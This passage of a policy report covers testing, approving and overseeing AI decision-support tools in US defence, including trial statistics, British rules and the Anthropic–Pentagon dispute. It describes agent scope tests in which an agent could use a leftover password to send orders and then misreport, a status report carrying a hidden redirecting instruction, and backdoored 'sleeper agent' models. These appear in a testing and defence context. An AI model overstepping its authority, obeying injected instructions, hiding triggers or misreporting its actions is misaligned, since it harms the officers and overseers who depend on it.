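One bad answer shows that a system has a fault, but it takes much more evidence to show that the system is good enough to use. That evidence has to concern a particular use, because a language model that writes good briefings may be poor at counting shells.

An agency first states what the system is for and how many errors it can accept. Testers then test the model, then the whole system with its real data, and then the system with its users operating it. If the results are good enough, an official approves the system for the stated purpose. Staff then monitor it and test it again when something important changes.

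### Stating the use and the error limit

A language model that answers supply officers' questions about ammunition needs a more specific description than "supports logistics" before it can be tested. A better description is that the tool gives officers the number of shells of each type a battalion holds, using status reports less than 12 hours old, and that nobody may send an order based on its answer alone. Testers can use these limits to decide which cases to include, and officers can use them to decide when to stop relying on the tool.

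The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm errors do and how many of them people catch. Suppose officers ask 1,000 questions a day and catch half of the wrong answers, and headquarters can cope with two uncaught errors a day. The tool can then be wrong at most 0.4% of the time, because 1,000 × 0.4% × 50% = 2. If nobody has measured how many errors officers catch, a cautious agency would assume they catch none, which lowers the limit to 0.2%.

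Different errors may also need different limits. The guns may run out of shells if the tool overstates the stock, while a truck may make an unnecessary trip if the tool understates it. If the tool indicates that it can't find the report, the officer loses only a few minutes.

### Testing the model, the system and the users

Agencies can easily get a model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models, but these scores may have little to do with the agency's task. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models hallucinated on roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. The ammunition tool works from a status report, so a model that often invents facts from memory might still copy a stock figure correctly, and one that recalls facts very well might misread a military abbreviation.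 The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) warned that technical measures of an AI system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. Authority to operate doesn't show how well a model does the task either, since it covers network security.

The agency can test the model itself by giving it several hundred old status reports and questions with known answers. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), requires testers to keep one set of test data hidden from the developers. Otherwise the developers could tune the model to the test, and a high score would be weak evidence that the model can handle new reports. The hidden set must also include cases unlike the training data and allow for erroneous inputs. For the ammunition tool, an erroneous input might be a blank field or a report that counts pallets instead of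 shells.

Next, testers connect the model to the real data store, search software and access controls. The model may read every report correctly but still give wrong answers if the search returns yesterday's reports. Testers can catch this by comparing the tool's answers with a physical count at a few battalions.

In the last test before approval, officers work through a realistic day with the tool, and testers score both the tool's answers and the orders the officers write. The manual requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. Testers could do this by planting errors, as in the tests of reviewers described earlier.

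An approval should name the model version, data sources, users and conditions that the tests covered. If another headquarters wants to use the same tool to count missiles for a bombing plan, the tool needs new tests, because the records are different and the errors could do more harm.

### How many trials are enough?

If a tool fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, this chance first drops below 5% at 299 trials. Testers who see no failures in 299 trials can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. The 95% means that a tool with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass this test less than 5% of the time.

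One failure doesn't have to end the test, but it raises the number of trials. The chance of at most one failure is

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1),

which first drops below 5% at 473 trials when p is 1%. The table gives the number of trials for other limits.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
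| Failure rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Showing that the ammunition tool meets its 0.4% limit would take 748 trials without a failure. Testing for very rare errors soon becomes expensive, which is a reason to measure how many errors people catch instead of demanding near-perfect software.

Short tests also reject many good tools. A tool with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would have a 78% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. With 628 trials and two failures allowed, it would pass about 39% of the time instead of 22%.

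Testers should choose the number of trials in advance. If they plan 299, see one failure and then decide to continue to 473, the chance that a tool with a 1% failure rate will pass rises from 5% to almost 8%, because it can pass at either point. If the developers correct the fault, the tool is a new version, and testers should start again with new cases.

### When the result no longer applies

These numbers assume that the trials are independent and resemble the real work. Asking 299 questions about the same three reports is closer to testing three cases than 299. The trials would also not resemble the real work if most of the reports came from a quiet exercise, because units in a war may send reports late, abbreviate more and skip fields. If only 30 of the 299 reports were written in a hurry, 30 correct answers on those would show only that the failure rate on such reports was below about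 10%.

The system needs to be tested again whenever there is a change to the model version, the search software, the data or the instructions that the agency gives the model. Engineers can't assume that a small change is harmless, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), because a model's output can shift with small changes in its input and depends in complex ways on the training data. The guidebook concludes that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

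Retesting takes a lot of work if people mark the answers. If an agency had approved 40 uses of one model and repeated a 299-trial test for each use after every update, it would run almost 12,000 trials per update, which would take about 1,000 hours to mark at five minutes each. Software can mark stock figures against stored answers in far less time, but people still have to read a sample of the summaries and plans.

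### Pentagon guidance on testing

The Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI does not apply to language models or other generative AI. The department said it would update the manual when test procedures for generative AI had matured. The guidebook also leaves the subject to a future edition. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a list with entries up to July 2026, still shows the original version of the manual, from December 2024. By July 2026, language models were already in wide use on GenAI.mil.

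Programme offices can still use the manual's methods, since hidden test data and tests with real users suit language models well. Under the defence authorisation act for 2026, a new Pentagon team is also due to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing before that framework is ready.

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying custom software. They took two hypothetical programmes through the planning phase on paper. One was an AI targeting tool that combined images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person. The other was conventional software that planned fuel-efficient flights.

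Lugo and Davis considered five concerns: data, testing, cybersecurity and traceability, upkeep, and human oversight. For each, they checked whether the rules contained specific instructions for a programme office, such as what a document must contain or what should trigger a decision. They rated the coverage as explicit, partial or absent.

The rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner. For the targeting tool, only testing was rated as explicitly covered, and only if the office also used supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. An office that overlooked this guidance might test the tool as if it were conventional software. The rules only partly covered the other four concerns. For example, they call for monitoring after deployment but do not specify how far accuracy must fall before the tool should be retrained.

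The Pentagon has many principles about accountability and the ability to switch a system off. But the pathway doesn't require a programme office to write an oversight plan, and it has no review in which someone must verify that users can override the tool. A programme could therefore start development before anyone had written down when users should not rely on the tool. Lugo and Davis propose a separate AI track within the pathway, with required documents and reviews.

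One person made all the ratings, and both programmes were hypothetical. The study shows where the rules are vague, but not how often this causes problems in real programmes. A good manager may write an oversight plan even if the rules don't require one. The rules also date from November 2025, before Hegseth's AI strategy.

### Who checks the tests?

The US military services run most of their own operational tests. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress established in 1983, independently oversees those tests and reports to lawmakers. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He expected to save $300 million a year by removing work he considered redundant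 or non-essential.

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 civilian posts before the cut, 106 of them filled, though GAO's breakdown by unit adds up to only 89 posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 30 posts in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reported that the Pentagon also terminated all the work that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, was doing for the office.

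The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 but only 173 in 2025. Some of those removed from oversight had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office also lost its unit for emerging technologies, and that by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track acquisition routes. Remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to assess, sometimes in fields they didn't know well.

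GAO found a greater risk that faulty weapons would reach troops, but no confirmed case of this happening. The published totals don't show how many of the programmes that left the list used AI. The testing office had difficulties with AI even before the cuts. Its January 2025 annual report stated that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against emerging technologies such as AI (Bertuca, 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*).

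More staff would not be enough if programmes still involved testers late. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on test policy, including involving testers earlier, testing in repeated rounds and getting continuing feedback from users. The Defense Department fully accepted seven and partly accepted five.

### The British directive

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its AI directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. Its cover note calls for adopting AI "at pace" while assuring Parliament and the public that the ministry is doing so safely. According to *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, a summary by the British law firm Burges Salmon, AI systems must perform reliably within the conditions they were designed for (their "operational design domain"), and safety assessments must include risks specific to AI.

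The British directive explicitly requires staff to monitor a system's performance "at an appropriate rate" and to continue assurance whenever someone modifies a model, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. Lugo and Davis found that the American triggers for further checks are scattered across several documents. But the British phrase "an appropriate rate" could mean every day or every year, and CSIS reports that the directive's duties have not yet carried over into procurement practice.

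Every major organisation within the ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. A named officer can insist on a test that a busy programme team would rather skip. Burges Salmon notes that the ministry's guide for suppliers also emphasises evidence about the whole system, not just the model's scores. The ministry, like the Pentagon, still has to turn sound principles into contract terms and regular test dates.

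### Logs, audits and a working fallback

After an error, investigators need to reconstruct what happened. For each answer, the ammunition tool's log should record the question, the reports the software retrieved and their dates, the model version and the output. It should also record whether the officer accepted the answer, changed it or called the battalion. Lugo and Davis warn that without a record linking the data, model and software versions, a programme office may not be able to tell whether a targeting failure came from hacked code, poisoned data or a compromised model.

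Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want agencies to preserve the reasoning that some models write out before answering. This reasoning can help investigators, but it may not reflect how the model actually reached its answer. The logs need protection, because a headquarters' questions about ammunition could reveal its plans.

The age at which data triggers a warning should depend on how quickly the facts change. An ammunition count may be too old after half a day, while a bridge's location may still be acceptable after a year. If the warning appears on most records, staff will get used to dismissing it, so the agency should count how often it appears and how often staff override it. Testers can check that the warning works by planting outdated records in a separate copy of the system.

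Users also need an easy way to report errors to someone who can fix them. But they report only the errors they notice, so few reports may mean either few errors or careless checking. A regular audit of a random sample of answers is more reliable, though it may take time to reveal a problem.

For example, experts could check 100 random answers a week from a tool that normally gets 1% wrong, and investigate if they found four or more errors. They would investigate unnecessarily about once a year. If the error rate tripled to 3%, they would have about a 35% chance of noticing each week, and would take almost three weeks on average. At 1,000 answers a day, the tool would give about 400 extra wrong answers in that time. A larger weekly sample would reveal the problem sooner.

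A change in the input data can be a sign of trouble before anyone has confirmed an error. For example, if the share of reports in an unfamiliar format jumps from 5% to 30%, the agency can investigate immediately. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to make it possible to detect this kind of change, known as data drift, in good time.

The manual also requires testers to support ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode. On a classified network, that means keeping the old model installed and compatible with the current data. An old model won't help if the data feed is at fault, so staff also need a way to do the work without the tool. The agency can test this by switching the tool off for a morning and timing how long officers take to collect the stock figures by phone. The Pentagon's order to stop using Claude showed that a model can become unavailable for reasons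 unrelated to its accuracy.

### Does an agent stay within its authorised scope?

Testers need to check an AI agent's actions as well as its answers. Suppose an agent may read stock records and draft ammunition orders, but only an officer may send them. Testers could put the agent in a copy of the network with a fake ordering system and simulate an emergency in which a battalion will run out of shells in two hours, the officer isn't replying, and a password someone forgot to remove would let the agent send the order itself. The agent passes if it drafts the order, reports the problem and stops. Testers have to record every step, because an agent could send the order and still write a final report that looks fine.

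In another test, a status report could contain a hidden instruction to change the delivery address. The agent should treat the report as information about ammunition, not as an order from its user.

Test tasks should be as long as real ones. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of exceeding its authority at each step, and the steps are independent, it has almost a 5% chance of doing so during a 50-step task. A five-step test would make it look about ten times safer.

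A developer may run its own scope tests before releasing a model, but a government agency can't rely on those alone, because its data and tools may lead the model to overstep in ways the developer never tested. The Pentagon wants to deploy models within 30 days of release, so an agency should build its scope tests before a new model arrives.

Even a good test can miss behaviour that someone has hidden. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally until a particular trigger appears. A random set of test cases would be very unlikely to contain the trigger. The network should therefore enforce the limits too, for example by rejecting any order that lacks an officer's approval. Testers can check this by trying to send such an order.

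### Is waiting riskier than using an untested tool?

Pentagon leaders argue that slow adoption is itself dangerous. Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," when he announced changes to weapons buying in November 2025. Defense One reported that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called the traditional way of working "the most risky course of action" in September 2026.

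Delaying a new tool does harm when it is better than the existing process. If staff get 5% of 1,000 daily answers wrong and the tool would get 3% wrong, each day of delay causes 20 avoidable errors, and a 30-day delay causes 600. But if the tool gets 8% wrong, using it adds 30 errors a day. Without testing both the tool and the staff, nobody can tell whether waiting or going ahead is riskier.

Testing also doesn't have to take long. An agency can collect test cases and correct answers before a model arrives, then run several hundred trials within days. Concern about delay is a good reason to remove duplicate paperwork, but it doesn't justify skipping a short accuracy test.

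Kane and Chaudhry support removing many of the old barriers, but they argue that the Pentagon hasn't built enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. A Pentagon board can waive testing rules that aren't in statute. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry say it named no office to do the work and directed no funding to it. They add that inadequate testing can itself slow adoption, because operators stop using tools they don't trust. The Navy crew who ignored faulty maintenance predictions are one example.

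The argument for independent testing is that a vendor wants to sell its product and a programme office wants to deliver on time, so both have reasons to choose easy cases. Independent testers can keep their cases hidden and report bad results to someone whose career doesn't depend on the programme. But they may be slower and know less about the work. A sensible compromise would be for programme offices to run the routine tests after each update. Independent testers would supply hidden cases, check a sample of the results and run the full test themselves where an error could kill someone.

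In an emergency, a commander may reasonably decide to use a tool before testing is complete. She can limit the risk by using the tool only for questions whose answers her staff can check quickly, such as whether a particular report has arrived. If the staff record each answer and the result of the check, their records can help testers decide whether to approve the tool for regular use.

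## Which laws, policies and contracts limit its use?

US rules for an AI tool depend heavily on who uses it and which network it runs on. A benefits office that uses software to rank claims must test and monitor it and give people a way to appeal. The law of war binds a headquarters that uses similar software to rank bombing targets, but no comparable public rules govern the software itself. Suppliers' contracts filled a small part of that gap until 2026, when a dispute over two contractual limits reached two federal courts.

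### What civilian agencies must do

OMB, the White House budget office, issued two memoranda in April 2025, one on using AI and one on buying it. The first sets its strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety.

An agency that wants software to decide which disability payments to stop must first test it under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, the quality of its data and the harm it could do. Once the software is in use, the agency must watch for falling performance, train the people who operate it and make sure that someone can intervene. A claimant who loses a payment must be able to have a person reconsider the decision.

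Agencies had a year to comply, and they must stop using any high-impact tool that does not. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a duty in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct a critical operation, and small pilots need not meet every duty. The agency itself also decides whether an output is the principal basis for a decision, and agencies have already moved tools out of the high-impact category on that ground.

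The memorandum on buying AI applies to most purchases that agencies have begun since October 2025. Contracts must bar the supplier from training its commercial models on an agency's non-public data without explicit consent. They must also make it practical to change suppliers and let the agency keep testing the product after delivery.

### Where the civilian rules stop

Neither memorandum covers AI in a national security system. The legal definition of such a system, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes in part, includes systems for intelligence, for commanding military forces, for equipment integral to a weapon and for handling classified information. Routine administrative software, including payroll and logistics applications, doesn't qualify merely because a military mission depends on it.

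The choice of network can therefore change the rules. If the Army ran a parts-forecasting tool on an unclassified network as ordinary business software, the OMB memoranda could apply. They would not apply once the tool moved to a secret network, even with the same model, faulty stock reports and officers.

The government can require an impact assessment of a targeting tool even if it keeps the assessment secret. Some exemption from publication is sensible, because a published assessment could show an enemy how to fool the tool.

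### Rules for defence and intelligence

The framework issued with President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 dealt directly with decision support, which few other rules do. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. They could not issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a warning that readers would recognise. The framework also prohibited removing people from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

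These limits may no longer apply. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order that had called for the memorandum and told officials to review what agencies had done under that order. As Kane and Chaudhry pointed out, Trump's June 2026 memorandum left no office responsible for assurance.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of such waivers. The fiscal year 2025 act states that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

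The directive covers weapons, so a program that only ranks targets doesn't need the reviews the directive requires, even if hurried staff strike everything near the top of the list. The White House's 2026 review of the directive could extend this requirement to such programs or loosen it for weapons.

Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, 2026, mostly removes limits. Under the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", he instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services. A supplier that signs can't forbid a use that the law allows. The remaining limits are the law and the department's own policies, which it can rewrite.

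### A gap in the international rules

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) identified the same gap internationally in 2025, with debate and rules centred on autonomous weapons and no dedicated process for decision support. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in a formal UN expert group since 2017. A system that proposes a thousand targets has mostly fallen outside that discussion because a person approves each one.

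The UN exchanges of June 2026 covered the broader subject of AI in the military domain, which includes decision support, logistics and intelligence analysis. They were informal, so governments could compare views but not adopt binding rules. This is a reasonable place to begin, because governments would struggle to agree on how to regulate decision support systems before agreeing on what they are.

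The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed AI law, but it has much the same exemption as the American civilian rules. It doesn't apply to systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force later uses the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use.

The military exclusion is striking because the Act's civilian duties would suit a targeting cell well. For high-risk systems, such as those that assess eligibility for public benefits, the Act will require logs, risk management and effective human oversight, and designers will have to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. For certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An army that uses face recognition exclusively for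 military purposes has no such duty under the Act.

In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936 covers AI across the ministry, including logistics forecasts and planning tools as well as weapons. Because it is an internal policy, the ministry can change it without a vote in Parliament. A person harmed by a British system would also find it harder to rely on the directive than on a statute.

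### Does decision support need rules of its own?

One argument against separate rules is that the law of war already covers the decision to attack. Before an attack, commanders must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, whether they use software, paper or both. The UN mission applied that duty to the Minab strike without a law about Maven. New rules would also have to define which tools they cover, and a broad definition could include every spreadsheet and digital map in a headquarters. If officers had to wait for a legal review of each update, they might keep using an older tool that makes more mistakes.

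The main argument for separate rules is that the law of war regulates attacks but includes few requirements for preparing the software. It doesn't specify who must test a ranking program, how old a database entry may be or how many targets one person may approve in an hour. Countries that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review whether new weapons and methods of warfare are legal, but lawyers disagree about whether this covers software that only makes recommendations. Without a clear duty to review the software before use, officials may not examine it closely until someone has died.

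A rule limited to software that nominates or ranks people, buildings or vehicles for attack would meet much of the objection about definitions. It would not cover parts forecasts or spreadsheets of fuel stocks. Users would have to test the software, display the date of each source, keep logs and set a maximum number of approvals per reviewer. The rule would still need exceptions for emergencies, and a military could make it worthless by treating every busy week as an emergency.

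### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Because so few rules cover decision support, a supplier's terms can matter a great deal. In March 2025, the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed staff to use the models to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

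According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department did not treat those limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

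Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. By the account of Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said no supplier would have a veto, and gave Anthropic until 5pm on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for products that could compromise government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to reconcile calling Claude a security risk with considering it important enough to compel its supply.

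Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He issued the formal designations on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

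Anthropic sued on March 9. It had to bring two cases because Hegseth had used two statutes, and challenges to actions under one of them go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

### Why the courts disagreed

In *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, the California court's temporary order of March 2026, Judge Rita Lin accepted that the department may choose a supplier that allows all lawful uses. She considered whether the government had broken the law by going further. She called the wisdom of Anthropic's limits a public policy question, which the courts did not have to decide.

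On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government's written case was largely a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The government did not rebut this evidence but then argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

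That risk exists in principle with every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The department and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. The government's remaining claim was that Anthropic couldn't be trusted because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also noted that officials were discussing joint work on Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

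The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. Much of the difference comes from the wording of the statutes, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The statute in the California case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage, maliciously alter or "otherwise subvert" a system, while the one in the Washington case concerns "any person" who may do such things or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that a supplier can manipulate a product without bad intent, and that Anthropic had done so by training Claude not to perform certain tasks.

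In the California order, by contrast, Lin found that Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was purely contractual and that the company had no technical way to enforce it. Anthropic does use training to shape Claude's behaviour, and someone who accepted Lin's finding might still think training can count as manipulation. But it would be harder to argue that Anthropic used training to enforce the two disputed limits.

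The statutes don't account for all of the judges' disagreements. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, while Katsas's majority found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute. The majority noted that the department had kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI. It also held that a hearing after the designation was enough, because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly.

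Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive because it appears beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that under the majority's reading, the government could designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, a normal feature of subscription software that the government might call a supply chain risk.

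### The position in December 2026

The September ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it. Defence contractors can still use Claude for unrelated work, because the ruling doesn't revive Hegseth's broader ban, which Lin found he had no authority to impose. The boundary is unclear in practice. National Law Review questions whether the restriction would cover a contractor's accounting software that uses Claude and indirectly supports a Pentagon contract, and expects some contractors to drop Anthropic's products altogether to avoid the question.

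On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision on the request appears to be public, so the September ruling stands for now.

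A rehearing is quite possible. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are not much to base a forecast on, and the full court could rehear the case without reversing the ruling.

### What other suppliers accepted

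OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It later published extracts and added a term on surveillance after public criticism. Google's terms are known only from press reports in April 2026. The table compares both companies' terms with the limits Anthropic wanted to keep.

| | General permission | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
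| Anthropic's position | Most uses | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI's published extracts | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons | No independent control of weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
| Google's reported terms | Any lawful government purpose | Not intended for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | Not intended for such weapons without appropriate human oversight |

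The companies' terms differ more than their wording suggests. OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on department policy, so it would weaken if the Pentagon relaxed its directive, whereas Anthropic's would have changed only if both sides agreed. OpenAI's wording on surveillance is in one way broader than Anthropic's, since it isn't confined to "mass" surveillance, but the word "intentional" could allow an analyst to collect Americans' data while looking for something else. Google's reported wording describes what the system is for, and reportedly gives the company no right to veto a lawful operation.

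OpenAI also said it would run its models in the cloud with its own safety software and involve staff with security clearances. These measures could give OpenAI more practical knowledge of how the Pentagon uses its models than Anthropic had. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". He runs a competitor and wrote the memo on the day his company lost its largest military customer, so his description needs checking against the full contract, which is not public.

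These terms, like the international rules, do little to limit ordinary decision support. Even under the contract of the strictest supplier, Anthropic, a commander could approve 1,000 targets from a ranked list without breaching the ban on lethal autonomous warfare, because a person would have approved each one.

### Should a supplier be able to refuse a lawful use?

One argument against letting suppliers restrict how the government uses AI is that voters can't replace the head of a software company as they can a government. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". If suppliers can forbid uses that worry them, another company could forbid the use of its products for arms shipments to an ally or intelligence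 work on a country where it sells phones.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects on practical grounds to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. As an example, Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception. Nobody directing a missile defence should have to wait for a supplier's approval. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei said that the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

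A supplier's best argument for restricting use is that it knows the product's limits. An aircraft manufacturer can specify a maximum load without taking control of military operations. Amodei made this kind of argument about autonomous weapons. If Claude misidentifies too many targets, the department can measure its errors, and both sides could agree to drop the restriction once a later version passes a test.

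The limit on surveillance is harder to defend on engineering grounds, because Claude might be very good at combining millions of Americans' records. That ability worries Anthropic, which argues that "lawful" use includes too much. US agencies have bought people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, although they would generally need one to demand the same records from a phone company. Having to read such records by hand limited how many people analysts could follow, and a language model removes much of that limit without any change in the law.

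But a gap in the law doesn't mean that a company should fill it. Congress could write both limits into a statute, which would bind every supplier's customers and leave the decision with elected officials. Until it does, any specific limits have to come from companies. It seems reasonable for a company to offer its product on restricted terms and for the government to buy elsewhere, as both Lin and Anthropic accepted. It is harder to say whether the government may also penalise the company for refusing.

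Seventeen former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, told the D.C. Circuit that such penalties would discourage AI companies from setting safeguards. They wrote that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The effect may be smaller than they fear, since OpenAI and Google still negotiated some limits after Anthropic's designation. But those limits are weaker or less certain, perhaps because the designation frightened the two companies or because they cared less about the restrictions than Anthropic did.

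The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic to the claim of financial harm and in April refused to suspend the designation. It weighed the harm to one company against interference in military procurement during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduces a passage in which the judges cited Amodei's statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. By September they could also cite reports that Anthropic's valuation had passed $900 billion. A smaller company that lost most of its customers because of such a designation might not survive long enough to win in court.

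### Who can check a limit on a classified network?

Anthropic could write limits into its contract with the Pentagon, but it had to trust the department to follow them because it had no way to check. According to the California order, the company couldn't see the department's prompts or directly observe how staff used the model. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything.

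Even full access to the prompts might not be enough to tell whether a use is permitted. Suppose an analyst asks a model to list everyone who visited three addresses last month. The request could be part of a lawful investigation with a warrant, or a search through the movements of a whole city. To tell which, a checker would need to know where the records came from, how many people they covered and what legal authority the analyst had. Engineers at the supplier who have security clearance are unlikely to see the warrant, even if they can see the prompt.

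Random checks are also poor at finding rare violations. If one prompt in 100,000 breaks the surveillance limit, a random sample of 300 has only a 0.3% chance of including one. A sample of 10,000 would raise that to about 10%, and a 95% chance would require about 300,000. An inspector would do better to first check the prompts with the highest risk scores and the projects that use large sets of Americans' data, then add a random sample.

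Someone inside the government would have to do this work. The department's own compliance staff have the access but answer to the leaders whose conduct they would check. An inspector general is more independent, and congressional committees with security clearances can demand information, though they seldom have the staff to read logs. A contract could also name an outside auditor with clearances, who would tell the supplier only whether the department had kept to the terms, without revealing any secrets.

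The auditor would need terms specific enough to check against evidence. "Appropriate human oversight" could mean an hour spent studying the original imagery or one click on a list. A contract could instead require that a named person open the underlying intelligence for each target, that the system record how long it stayed open, and that no reviewer approve more than a fixed number of targets per hour. The auditor could use logs to check whether staff had met these conditions, but not whether the reviewer was paying attention. The Pentagon could put the same requirements into its own policy even if no supplier asked for them.

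## Who answers for a decision that AI informed?

Suppose a welfare office's software calculates a debt that a woman doesn't owe, and a clerk sends her the bill. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, and the clerk may deserve none if he couldn't have known the bill was wrong. Legal liability concerns whom a court can punish or order to pay, and the court may order the government to refund anything she paid. Institutional accountability concerns who must explain the mistake to a body that can impose consequences, and that person may be the head of the agency.

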